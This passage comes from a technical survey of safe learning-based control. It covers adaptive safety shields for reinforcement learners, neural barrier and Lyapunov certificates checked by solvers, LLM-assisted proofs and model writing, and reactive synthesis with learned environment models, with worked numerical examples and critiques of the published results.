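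Suppose f is now known to be at most zero at the train's current position. Over the next 450 metres f can rise to at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125, so the train can brake at 2.875 m/s² or more and needs at most 157 metres to stop. As the train moves on, f may rise above zero, so the model includes a bound y on f that grows at the rate kv, and the proof covers this growth too.

The shield's fallback in this case is full braking, and it lets more actions through as the bounds tighten.

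### Bounds from noisy measurements

μlearning has no statistical treatment of noisy observations, whereas Feng and colleagues build one into the shield. Suppose the train measures the slope's effect at positions x_i and obtains values ω_i, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements gives a bound that fails with probability at most ε:

f(x) ≤ average of (ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + σz/√n,

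where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. If σ = 1 m/s², one measurement has an error margin of 5.6 m/s², which is useless when F is 2.5. With 25 measurements the margin is about 1.1. Distant measurements make the bound looser, however, so large batches suit smooth tracks with noisy sensors and small batches suit irregular tracks with accurate sensors.

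The shield subtracts each ε from a *safety budget* that the designer fixes in advance. A learned *inference policy* decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it has no access to the measured values. The shield also forbids reusing a measurement in a later control cycle. Without these rules, the learner could keep the favourable readings and discard the rest, which would invalidate the statistics.

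The theorem guarantees that the system satisfies the safety condition at all times with probability at least 1 minus the budget. Only updates to the bounds carry a risk. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing and the proof still applies. The guarantee requires that the real system obey the model's equations and limits, that the noise follow the stated distribution, and that the initial state and bounds satisfy the invariant.

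### Experiments with adaptive shields

Feng and colleagues ran four simulated case studies, one in two versions. They compared an unshielded learner, an adaptive shield and a fixed shield that never tightens its bounds. The table gives the return (total reward) after training and the unshielded learner's number of crashes during training, both averaged over three runs.

| Task | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes, unshielded |
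|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, and the adaptive one recovered much or all of the return that the fixed one lost. With the fixed shield, the robot could not cross the river, and its return of −5.0 is the penalty for spending all 50 steps on the wrong bank. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

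The aircraft could manoeuvre less sharply if the other aircraft was following the collision-avoidance rules. Two independent signs could indicate this, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. The allowed probability of error was 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the shield required both signs before allowing the gentler manoeuvre.

The return also depended on which statistical inequality bounded the noise. On the hilly track, Feng and colleagues got a return of 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality. With Chebyshev's, which is looser here, the return fell to 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield.

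On the smooth tracks, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, while budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less led to none. The theorem would allow an average of about 400 crashes over the 4,000 or more episodes, so the 124 crashes are consistent with it. The simulators satisfied the shields' assumptions by design, so these results do not show whether a real railway would satisfy them.

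### Expert effort and the unlimited horizon

The four case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial hints, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can do the other five in under an hour. Someone must also devise the model, the controller and the invariant, which takes considerable skill.

Other systems require much more work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) describe a nuclear plant's coolant system that took an expert three days to verify. They connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and obtained proofs for this system and four others, with a limit of $24 on language-model calls. KeYmaera X's own automation could prove none of the five. People wrote all the models of these systems, so the method reduces the work of proving but does not help establish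 that the models are right.

This effort gives the engineer a proof that holds for unlimited time and for every parameter value the assumptions allow. Most of the work happens before the machine runs, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments shielding took less than 15 per cent of training time. Shields that compute reachable sets over a fitted model need no expert proof, but they mostly cover only a limited time horizon.

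A limited horizon may be enough for a train, because a plan that ends with the train at rest before e stays safe afterwards. The expert's effort is easier to justify for a process such as a chemical reaction, which may have no safe resting state that it can reach.

### Language models that learn the rules from data

Language models can also propose the candidate models. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, asked them to write simulators from samples of recorded transitions, accepted each program that reproduced its sample, and gave it to a planner. In one test, a cart moves along a line with a wall. With the wall at its most distant position, a random run hit it with probability 0.0024, so 100 runs would all miss it 79 per cent of the time.

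In the tests with one-dimensional obstacles, every sample without a collision led to an accepted program that left out the obstacle, and the planner drove into it. When the sample included a collision, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 cases. With two-dimensional obstacles, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule. A set of candidate models written this way can therefore lack an accurate one even when the data contain evidence of what is missing. Aguilar Martín's method does not try to prove safety.

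*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs, though for puzzle games rather than physical control. The system plays a game whose rules are hidden and writes its guesses about the rules as Python programs. If an observation contradicts a guess, the system must revise or withdraw it before continuing to play. It then translates the rules into the language of the theorem prover Lean and proves which goals are reachable. A proof that no sequence of moves can win has the same form as a proof that no trajectory enters the unsafe set.

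For two levels, Pan and colleagues set the move limit just below the number a win requires. In all six runs, the system proved that its learned rules allowed no win within the limit. Each proof also gave a minimum number of moves needed to win, which was correct for the real game in four runs. In the other two, it was too high because some of the learned rules were wrong. When told only that a shorter win existed, the system revised its rules and proved the correct minimum in both runs.

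Pan and colleagues prove that such a result carries over to the real game if the learned model can reproduce every optimal winning sequence. For one puzzle, they could check an impossibility proof directly against all 52,500 transitions generated by the game's code, but an engineer has no such complete list for a car or a train.

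## Neural models and controllers checked by a solver

A car or a train has too many possible transitions to list, but a solver can check an inequality over a whole region of states at once. Engineers can therefore use functions more flexible than polynomials or hand-written control rules, usually *neural networks*. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple operations. A training program adjusts its many coefficients, called weights, to reduce a number called the loss.

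The most general version uses three networks. One predicts the next state, one chooses the input, and the third is the certificate B. The loss includes a penalty for every sampled state that violates a barrier condition, such as an initial state where B is above η. A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the conditions, so training alternates with a check of the whole region in a counterexample-guided loop.

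### A margin for the model's error

The checker uses predicted next states, so even a complete check says nothing about the real system unless someone bounds the prediction error. Write f̂ for the learned model and π for the controller. Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than ε in the set that the engineer wants to certify:

‖f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x))‖ ≤ ε wherever B(x) ≤ η.

Suppose also that B changes by at most L per unit of distance. The real next state is within ε of the predicted one, so

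B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ B(f̂(x, π(x))) + L·ε.

The solver therefore only has to show that the right-hand side is at most η wherever B(x) ≤ η. The real next state then also satisfies B ≤ η, and the same argument applies to every later step, so the guarantee has no time limit.

In the earlier scalar example, a was between 1.15 and 1.35 and the noise was at most 0.1. If the model is x⁺ = 1.25x + u and the controller is u = −0.5x, the predicted next state is 0.75x. For x between −1 and 1, the model is wrong by at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With B(x) = |x| and η = 1, the largest predicted value of B is 0.75, and since L is 1, the model error adds at most 0.2. The total of 0.95 is below η, so the controller passes. It would pass with any error up to 0.25.

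The choice of certificate affects how much error the check can tolerate. The certificate B(x) = x² describes the same safe set, but its slope reaches 2 and its largest predicted value is 0.5625, so it tolerates an error of only 0.4375/2, or about 0.22. Multiplying B by ten does not change the tolerated error, because L and the gap below η both grow tenfold.

The margin excludes some sets that are invariant. If the system takes one boundary state to another, there is no room for L·ε and the check fails. The bound ε must also hold at states without recordings, so it has to come from a Lipschitz constant, a complete list of the terms in the dynamics, or a statistical estimate, such as one from conformal prediction.

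### Building a model that the controller stabilises

The first joint training methods aimed for stability. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory, so the system approaches the target. Manek and Kolter (2019) modeled systems without inputs and built a Lyapunov function into the model, which made it stable whatever its weights. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano, 2022) extended this to systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and u is the input. The method learns f, the controller and V together, but requires g, which describes how the input acts, to be known.

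Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, removed that requirement. Their method starts from an unrestricted network f̂(x, u) and corrects it. Let u*(x) be the learned controller, ∇V the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and α a chosen rate. The corrected model is

f*(x, u) = f̂(x, u) − ∇V(x) · max(0, s(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²,

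where s(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀ f̂(x, u*(x)) + αV(x).

If V already falls at a rate of at least αV under the learned controller, s(x) is zero or negative and the model stays as it is. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough velocity along the gradient of V to make V fall at exactly αV. The correction at a given state is the same for every input.

The loss is the squared error of f* on the recordings, with up to twice the weight on those whose input is close to what the controller would choose. It doesn't directly reward good control, but training still improves the controller. Suppose the real system is ẋ = x + u, f̂ already matches it, V = x² and α = 1. The controller u = −0.5x is too weak, because the real state would grow at the rate 0.5x. The correction subtracts x from the model, giving ẋ = u, and the weak controller works in this corrected model. But a recording at x = 1 with u = 0 has a velocity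 of 1, while the corrected model predicts 0. With this V, training can remove the error by strengthening the controller to u = −1.5x, which makes the correction zero.

Min and colleagues also prove a result about the real system. Let e be the largest error on the recordings, and let δ be the largest distance from any pair (x, u*(x)) to the nearest recording. If L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model, the model's error is at most (L₁ + L₂)δ + e. The real system reaches a ball of radius r around the target if

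M · [(L₁ + L₂)δ + e] < α·p·r²,

where M is the steepest slope of V outside the ball and p is a number such that V(x) is at least p‖x‖². This is the L·ε margin in continuous time, with M in place of L. Kashima and colleagues have a similar theorem, in which the network's weights give the bound on the slope of V. The permitted error in their theorem shrinks to zero at the target, because V has less and less room to fall there.

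Min and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples from each of three simulated systems with two state variables: an oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path. The learned controllers brought the systems to their targets, but the theorem probably does not cover these results. For the pendulum, 100,000 evenly spread samples would be about 0.19 apart, so a point could be about 0.16 from the nearest sample. The pendulum's rate of change can vary by 33 per unit of distance, so the first term of the error bound alone is about 5. The theorem allows an error of only about 0.44 for a ball of radius 1, with α = 5 (the larger of the two values in the experiments) and V = 0.5‖x‖².

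The proof also assumes that the state stays in the sampled region on its way to the target, which is itself a safety condition.

### From stability to safety

A stable closed loop can still violate a safety condition. For example, the two-variable loop from van Waarde and colleagues goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) before it settles at zero, so it violates a condition that the second variable stay below 0.9.

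The simplest way to get safety from a Lyapunov function is to use one of its level sets as the invariant set, as with the ellipsoids of De Persis and Tesi.

An engineer could also build safety into the model by replacing V in the correction formula with B − η. Under the learned controller, B could then rise no faster than α(η − B), which reaches zero at the boundary, so the model could never leave the set B ≤ η. Kashima and colleagues cite earlier work that built invariant sets into models of systems without inputs. The correction changes only the dynamics, so the loss and the checker would still have to handle the conditions on initial and unsafe states. The formula also depends on continuous time, where the condition is linear in the model's velocity. In discrete time, the condition applies B to the next state, and the smallest adequate correction usually has no simple formula.

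### Whether joint training makes the model optimistic

Min and colleagues show that their construction gives a stable model even when all the weights are random, so the model's stability is not evidence about the real system. The only evidence is how well the model fits the data. Where there are no recordings, the correction can change the model without worsening the fit. If all the recordings in the example above lay between −1 and 1, training could produce a controller that is too weak for the real system outside that range, together with a model in which that controller works.

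This is the reverse of set-membership design, which prepares for the worst model that fits the data. Suppose again that nobody pressed the brake pedal beyond 0.3. The dry-road and wet-road models fit the recordings equally well, but a training objective that rewards a large safe set favours the dry-road model, because stronger brakes let the car start braking at 17 metres instead of 23. Mulagaleti and Bemporad's joint method has the same tendency. Their test on further samples can reveal an optimistic model only where those samples lie.

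An optimistic model does no harm if the engineer bounds its error independently of the training. Any departure from the real system then increases ε, and the certificate must compensate with a larger margin, L·ε. The model becomes dangerous if the engineer uses the training error as ε or omits the margin.

### Training the parts in sequence

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) train a dynamics network, then a controller that imitates an existing planner, then a barrier function, freezing each before starting the next. The safety condition plays no part in training the dynamics model. While the vehicle runs, a small optimisation problem changes the controller's input as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition.

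They give three reasons for this order. An engineer can test each part against its own criterion and calculate how each part's error affects the final input, and the training objectives do not compete. By contrast, SABLAS, a 2022 method that learns the dynamics and a safety filter together, treats safety and input limits as penalties in one loss, so training may allow some violations in return for better performance elsewhere.

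On SABLAS's own benchmark, Vamsi and colleagues kept the input within its limits in every episode, while SABLAS did so in 53.38 per cent. Their optimisation problem imposes the input limits as hard bounds, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training in sequence. A jointly trained controller can have hard limits too. Min and colleagues pass the controller's output through tanh, which always lies between −1 and 1, and scale the result to the permitted range.

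With sequential training, too, the certificate depends on the learned model. Vamsi and colleagues label a state safe if at least one emergency manoeuvre, simulated with the learned dynamics, avoids a collision. If the dynamics network overestimates how hard the vehicle can brake, some of these labels are wrong. *V-OCBF* (2025) keeps learned dynamics out of certificate training because such models extrapolate badly beyond their data.

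In simulated races at 4 metres per second, the filter reduced unsafe runs from 12 to 0 on 200 new track layouts. There is no proof that the vehicle avoids every collision, because the optimisation may relax the barrier condition when it would otherwise have no solution.

### How a solver checks a network

An engineer gives a *satisfiability solver* the negation of the property to be proved. Any solution is a violation of the property, and if no solution exists, the property is proved. The solver Z3 can decide this exactly for polynomials. Networks often contain functions such as sine or tanh, for which researchers use dReal, a solver based on interval arithmetic.

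Interval arithmetic calculates bounds on a formula from bounds on its variables. Take h(x) = x² − x + 0.3, which is at least 0.05 everywhere. For x between 0 and 1, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 0, so the method gives bounds of −0.7 and 1.3 on h. These bounds are loose because the method treats the two terms as if they varied independently. The solver therefore splits the interval and bounds h on each piece. Pieces of width 1/16 are still too wide to prove that h is positive near x = 0.5, but with pieces of width 1/32 the lower bound is positive everywhere.

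With 32 pieces per variable, three variables would need about 33,000 boxes and six would need more than a billion. A solver splits only where it has to, but the work still grows quickly with the number of variables. dReal also limits how finely it splits, so a violation it reports may be a false alarm, but its finding that no violation exists is reliable.

Three other works show the range of methods and guarantees, along with one already introduced:

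- Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use Z3 and dReal to check barrier certificates.
- Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use dReal to check a controller and a Lyapunov function.
- Strong and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant and a grid of samples instead of a solver.
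- Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, calculate bounds for whole sets of states during training.

| Work | Systems | State variables | Samples of the system | Run time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooding and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 5 to 7 | not given | the fitted model, and the true system if the list of terms is complete and the data have no noise |
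| Hu and colleagues | 3 | 2 or 3 | 50 to 300 | not given | as above, or every model consistent with the data if the noise is bounded |
| Strong and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 441 to 10,201 | 1 to 110 s per iteration | the true system, if the Lipschitz constant is valid |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 13 | 2 to 9 | none | 0.5 to 19 s on average | the equations the user supplies |

### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

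*k-induction*, introduced earlier, allows a certificate to rise temporarily. In the version that Wooding and colleagues use, there is a number k of steps and a permitted rise c such that:

1. B is at most 0 on every initial state;
2. B is above (k − 1)c on every unsafe state;
3. B rises by at most c in one step from any state where B is at most (k − 1)c;
4. from any state where B is at most 0, B is no higher after k steps than it was before them.

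Every k steps, B is back at 0 or below. In between it can rise at most k − 1 times, by c each time, so it never reaches the values of the unsafe states.

The unsafe states may have to be much farther away than the real trajectories require. For example, suppose the initial states of the earlier loop, which goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), fill the unit circle, and B is the squared distance from the origin minus 1. The conditions hold for k = 3 if c is about 0.93, so every unsafe state must have a squared distance above 2.87, even though the squared distance along the real trajectories never exceeds 1.33.

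Wooding and colleagues apply the data-matrix formula to a list of terms that may occur in the dynamics, as TRUST does, and pass the resulting model to the solver. They test a polynomial system, a pendulum and a system with exponential and trigonometric terms. None of these systems has an input left to choose, so the method verifies a closed loop but does not design a controller. The polynomial system, with k = 3, took seven rounds of training and checking, and the pendulum took eight. The third system took two, with a certificate network of only four hidden units. A larger k makes the solver's formulas more complicated. For example, the polynomial system has degree 2, so its state after three steps has degree 8, and a quadratic certificate of that state has degree 16.

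All three certificates fail the ordinary conditions, so these particular functions needed k-induction. Wooding and colleagues present this as evidence that k-induction was necessary, but every safe discrete-time system also has an ordinary certificate.

The proof for the third system also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the state never leaves the region the solver checks, the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. Under the published equations, a trajectory that starts at (1.5, −1), a permitted initial state, leaves the square after 11 steps. The certificate does not cover the trajectory after that. An engineer could close the gap by treating everything outside the square as unsafe, but this system would then violate the safety specification.

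### A neural controller with noisy data

Hu and colleagues first identify the model by regression on a list of possible terms, then train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. They test this on the chaotic Lorenz system, an iron ball held up by a magnet, and an inverted pendulum. dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions in all three cases, but the verified region for the Lorenz system extends only one unit in each direction from the target, whereas the uncontrolled system swings by about 20 units.

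The pendulum data contain errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change. To cover every model consistent with the data, Hu and colleagues add two quantities to the condition that V must fall. One grows with the slope of V and the noise bound, and the other grows at states where the data provide little information about the terms that matter there. Together they outweigh the effect of any noise within the bound, so they act as an L·ε margin whose ε varies from state to state. A single number balances the two quantities, and the training program adjusts it along with the networks.

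More data can make the proof harder in this method, because Hu and colleagues bound the total noise in the data set and that bound grows with each sample. They could certify the pendulum with up to 1,000 samples. Set-membership methods avoid this problem by intersecting the sets of models that each sample allows on its own.

A Lyapunov function V and its rate of change are both zero at the target, so interval bounds near the target always include zero and the solver cannot confirm a strict inequality. Barrier certificates mostly avoid this problem. For Lyapunov functions, Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's search and analyse it with a linear approximation. This analysis needs a bound on the curvature of the dynamics inside the ball, which they estimate as the largest curvature found at densely sampled points. The samples give numerical evidence for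 the bound but do not prove it, although interval arithmetic could supply a rigorous one.

### Lipschitz grids

Strong and colleagues use the recorded states as the corners of triangles that cover the region. Their barrier function W is linear on each triangle and continuous across the edges, which makes it equivalent to a network of the common ReLU type. Because they choose the values at the corners directly, they can impose the safety conditions as hard constraints in an optimisation problem, instead of training with penalties and checking afterwards. The safe set consists of the states where W is at most zero. At each corner x of a triangle they require

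W(x⁺) + b·L·c < γW(x),

where b is the steepest slope of W, L is now the Lipschitz constant of the system, c is the largest distance between the triangle's corners, and γ is a non-negative number for that triangle. The product L·c replaces ε. It limits how far the system's behaviour inside a triangle can differ from what the corners suggest, so the method needs no dynamics model.

For a nonlinear system without inputs, the samples were 0.02 apart and L was 4.05, so the longest side of a triangle was about 0.028 and L·c was about 0.11. Every sampled step from the edge of the safe set therefore had to land at least 0.11 inside it, in a region only 2 units wide. The method needed 10,201 samples and 78 iterations. The same spacing with four state variables would require about 100 million samples.

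In principle, the engineer can sample densely only where the proof requires it. When Strong and colleagues added samples this way for a linear system, they used 453, more than the 441 on the uniform grid. Their only example with a control input is also linear, and it used 21 inputs at each of 441 states.

### Proving the certificate during training

Most methods train on individual points and check whole regions afterwards. Kranzlmüller and colleagues calculate the loss over whole regions, so a loss of zero is itself the proof. They represent each region by a *zonotope*, a linear image of a box, and pass it through the network layer by layer. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly to another. After each nonlinear layer, the method encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope.

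The loss penalises the lowest value that B could take on the unsafe states and the highest value it could take on the initial states. The third barrier condition applies only where B is zero, but this boundary moves whenever the weights change. The method therefore splits the state space at every training step, discards the pieces where B cannot be zero, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest.

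The method found a valid certificate for all 13 test systems from each of ten random starting points. On a linear system with eight state variables, it took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 per cent of runs. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one with two state variables and an exponential term, where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.0. Difficulty depended more on the form of the equations than on their number, since a nonlinear system with nine state variables took 1.1 seconds. The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network for each system, and with the smallest network the method never succeeded on the exponential system.

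These systems have known equations and no controller to learn. The method could be extended to a learned model because it already encloses the system's velocity in a set. Adding a ball of radius ε to that set would make a loss of zero cover every system within ε of the model.

None of these four works checks a neural model of the dynamics. The closest precedent is a 2022 method by Ruikun Zhou and colleagues. It learns such a model, and the solver's check uses Lipschitz bounds on the model's error. According to Min and colleagues, the method requires the system's Lipschitz constant and a linear model of the system's behaviour near the target, so the engineer must already know a good deal about the system.

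## Finite-state models learned from traces and controllers synthesised from temporal logic

A solver that checks a neural network cannot visit every state in a continuous region, so it splits the region into boxes. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can check them all and decide exactly whether any controller can maintain a condition forever. *Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of such controllers. An engineer who has only recordings of a system must first learn a finite model from them.

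### Synthesis as a game against the environment

Suppose an arbiter controls access to a resource that two processes share. At each step, process 1 may send a request r₁ and process 2 a request r₂, and the arbiter can issue a grant g₁ or g₂. The requests are the controller's inputs and the grants are its outputs. A *Mealy machine* describes such a controller with finitely many states and a table that gives, for each state and combination of requests, the grants to issue and the next state.

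In linear temporal logic (LTL), the specification is

□(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ □(r₁ → ◇g₁) ∧ □(r₂ → ◇g₂),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or later". The first part is a global safety specification, which forbids two grants at once. An arbiter that never grants anything would satisfy it, so the other two parts require a grant for every request.

Synthesis treats the environment, here the two processes, as an opponent that may send any requests in any order. A specification is *realisable* if some machine satisfies it whatever the environment does. Deciding whether an LTL formula is realisable takes, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

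Safety conditions on their own are easier to handle. They lead to a *safety game*, in which the system and the environment move a token along the edges of a graph, and the system wins if the token stays on safe positions forever. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, solve such games by finding a *winning set*, which must meet four conditions:

1. It contains every initial position.
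2. It contains only safe positions.
3. Wherever the system moves, at least one move stays in the set.
4. Wherever the environment moves, every move stays in the set.

In a game, a winning set is the equivalent of an invariant set, and the controller only has to choose moves that stay inside it. On a finite graph, a computer can start with all the safe positions and keep deleting those that violate condition 3 or 4 until none remain. The system can win if all the initial positions are left.

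On an infinite graph this deletion may never finish, so Neider and Markgraf use a counterexample-guided loop. In their example, a robot moves one unit left or right along a line at each turn and must never go below 0. The system moves it when it is between 0 and 1, the environment when it is between 1 and 2, and so on alternately. The robot starts between 0 and 1. The learner proposes five sets in turn: the empty set, the whole line, and the intervals from 0 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3. The first four each violate a different condition. The fifth is a winning set, because the environment can only move the robot from the interval between 1 and 2 to one of its neighbours, and the system then moves it back.

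The loop learns the winning set, but the checker requires a model of the game's transitions. If the machine is unknown, that model must be learned first.

### Synthesis from a specification and a few examples

A specification in temporal logic can leave many design choices open. For the arbiter, Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, found that three synthesis tools all return a machine that ignores the requests and gives each process access in turn. This is correct but inefficient. The online demonstration of one of the tools, Strix, adds three formulas to prevent unrequested grants, and the resulting machine has nine states. Balachander and colleagues instead add two example runs:

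- Nobody makes a request and nobody gets a grant. Process 1 then makes a request and gets a grant, and after that process 2 does the same.
- Both processes make a request and process 1 gets a grant. At the next step there are no new requests, and process 2 gets its grant.

Their algorithm generalises from the examples in three steps:

1. It arranges the examples in a tree that starts from the initial state.
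2. It tries to merge each state of the tree with an earlier one. It keeps a merge only if the outputs do not conflict and the partial machine can still be completed into one that satisfies the specification.
3. It fills in the missing transitions one by one, keeping the specification realisable and reusing existing states where possible.

For the arbiter, the algorithm merges the initial state with every state in which no request is waiting. It does not merge the state in which process 2 is waiting, because process 1 would then get every grant if both processes kept making requests. The two remaining states have transitions for five of the eight combinations of state and requests. The third step has to add at least one more state to handle a request from process 1 while process 2 is waiting.

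Balachander and colleagues prove that, with the right examples, the algorithm can return any correct machine that has no superfluous states. If the machine has n states and m transitions, some set of at most m + n² examples is enough, and adding more of the machine's own runs does not change the result. The length of each example grows at most with n². They prove this for safety specifications and extend it to LTL. For an arbiter with three states and 12 transitions, the bound is 21 examples, but two were enough to produce the machine they wanted. The computing time is polynomial in the total size of the examples, so adding examples takes little time compared with the synthesis itself.

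They also synthesised a controller for a lift with two floors. Without examples, the lift sometimes changed floors when nobody had pressed a button. With three examples, the algorithm took 3.1 seconds to find a controller that moved the lift only when necessary.

The examples describe the controller, while the environment may do anything the specification allows. A badly chosen example cannot make the controller violate the specification, but it can make the controller inefficient or make the specification unrealisable, which the algorithm reports. But the method learns nothing about the machine under control. In the lift example, the lift's position is one of the controller's outputs, so the specification assumes that the lift always goes where the controller sends it.

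### Learning the environment and shielding the learner

To learn an unknown environment, the engineer needs traces of how it responds. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, start without a model and repeat three steps:

1. A reinforcement-learning agent explores for 1,000 episodes and records its actions and observations.
2. A program learns a Markov decision process from all the traces so far.
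3. A second program uses this model to compute a shield, which blocks risky actions in the next round.

The program in step 2 also merges the states of a tree, but it uses a statistical test to decide which ones. It merges two states if what followed them in the traces does not differ significantly, so with little data it can merge a dangerous state with a harmless one.

For each action, the shield uses the model to calculate the highest possible probability of staying safe over the next two steps. It blocks the action if this probability is less than 95 per cent of the best action's. It can therefore allow a 5 per cent risk even when a completely safe action exists, and an agent that took this risk 30 times would have a 21 per cent chance of staying safe.

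Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 grid worlds, with three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent had to reach a goal without falling into a pit, and on slippery tiles it could slide in the wrong direction. They trained the agent for 30,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Layout | Three smallest worlds | Larger worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag path between pits | almost no difference | better with the shield; in the two largest, unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal consistently |
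| Slippery shortcuts near pits | hardly any difference | hardly any difference |
| Walls | hardly any difference | better with the shield; in the largest, shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes and unshielded agents never did |

In the wall worlds, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the world had tiles. The model used only the terrain type and whether a pit was next to the agent, so the designers had already chosen the information that mattered for safety.

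The shield offers little protection early in learning. The first shield allows every action, and in the fourth-smallest zigzag world the agents kept falling into pits for about 7,000 episodes. During training, the method treats an action as harmless in any model state where the data contain no example of it. Treating such actions as harmful would prevent exploration, so Tappler and colleagues recommend doing so only for the final shield. They acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations to learn what is dangerous. The learned model approaches the true one as the data grow without limit, but the method gives no guarantee for any finite amount of data. Other methods provide such a guarantee by replacing each estimated probability with an interval.

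### Cutting a continuous system into cells

A car's speed and its distance from the car in front can take infinitely many values. An engineer can obtain a finite game by dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as a position. The controller chooses an input, and the environment then chooses any cell the real system might reach. This model is called a *symbolic abstraction*. By the inclusion argument, a controller that wins the game also keeps the real system safe.

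The scalar system from the set-membership example, x⁺ = ax + u + w, shows how this works. The input is at most 0.5 in size, the noise is at most 0.1, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The first recording left a between 1.1 and 1.5. Divide the safe range into ten cells of width 0.2:

- From the cell between 0.8 and 1, the next state can be 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 even with full input towards zero. The algorithm deletes this cell and the one opposite it.
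- From the cell between 0.6 and 0.8, full input leads to states between 0.06 and 0.8, which are all in surviving cells.
- The cells closer to zero also have suitable inputs, so the deletion stops.

The winning set runs from −0.8 to 0.8, as in the exact calculation. With four cells of width 0.5, it runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, because the algorithm has to keep or delete each cell as a whole.

Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020) build such a model from data for systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, u) + d(x) + v, where f is known, d is unknown and the noise v is bounded. They estimate d by *Gaussian process regression*, which gives a prediction for each state and a margin of uncertainty that narrows near the recorded data. If the engineer knows a bound on a measure of d's size and roughness, they can calculate a margin that always contains the true value. The finite model uses a grid of points, each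 representing the states around it. From each point, the model allows a transition to every point consistent with the margin, the noise and the distance between the real state and the grid point.

Their method also collects the data safely. It starts from a small invariant set with a known controller, which the engineer can try to compute from a crude bound on d. In each later round, the latest solution of the game determines which inputs are allowed, and the controller chooses the one that leads to the state where d is most uncertain. The algorithm then updates the model and solves the game again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the system stays safe throughout and that the winning set never shrinks as data accumulate. Unlike the agents in the grid worlds, this system never has to violate the condition to learn. But the engineer must already have f, bounds on d and the noise, and a safe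 controller.

In a cruise-control simulation, the unknown part was the air resistance on two cars. After six rounds of 80 measurements, the winning set was close to the one computed with the true air resistance.

### How the number of cells grows

The cruise-control model's three state variables are the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them. The leading car's speed ranges from 18 to 25, the following car's from 15 to 25, and the gap from 30 to 100. With a spacing of 0.5, the full grid has 15 × 21 × 141 = 44,415 points. The safety condition excludes some of these, and the final model has 35,017 states, 11 inputs and 296,727 transitions.

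Like the number of samples that a Lipschitz bound requires, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 values per variable, the numbers are:

| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 64 million |
| 9 | 512 billion |
| 12 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by about 8 for three variables and by about 4,096 for twelve. A coarser grid has fewer points, but each point represents a larger region, so the model allows more next states and the winning set may shrink or disappear.

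Hashimoto and colleagues update transitions only where new data have reduced the uncertainty enough, and they reuse results from earlier rounds when solving the game. These shortcuts made the computation much faster but the winning set somewhat smaller. They do not reduce the number of grid points.

### Controllers with conditions on the plant

Solving a large game again for every new machine takes a lot of computation. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, aim to reuse one controller for many machines, or *plants*. They attach a condition to each output the controller could choose, and the controller may choose that output only if the plant meets the condition.

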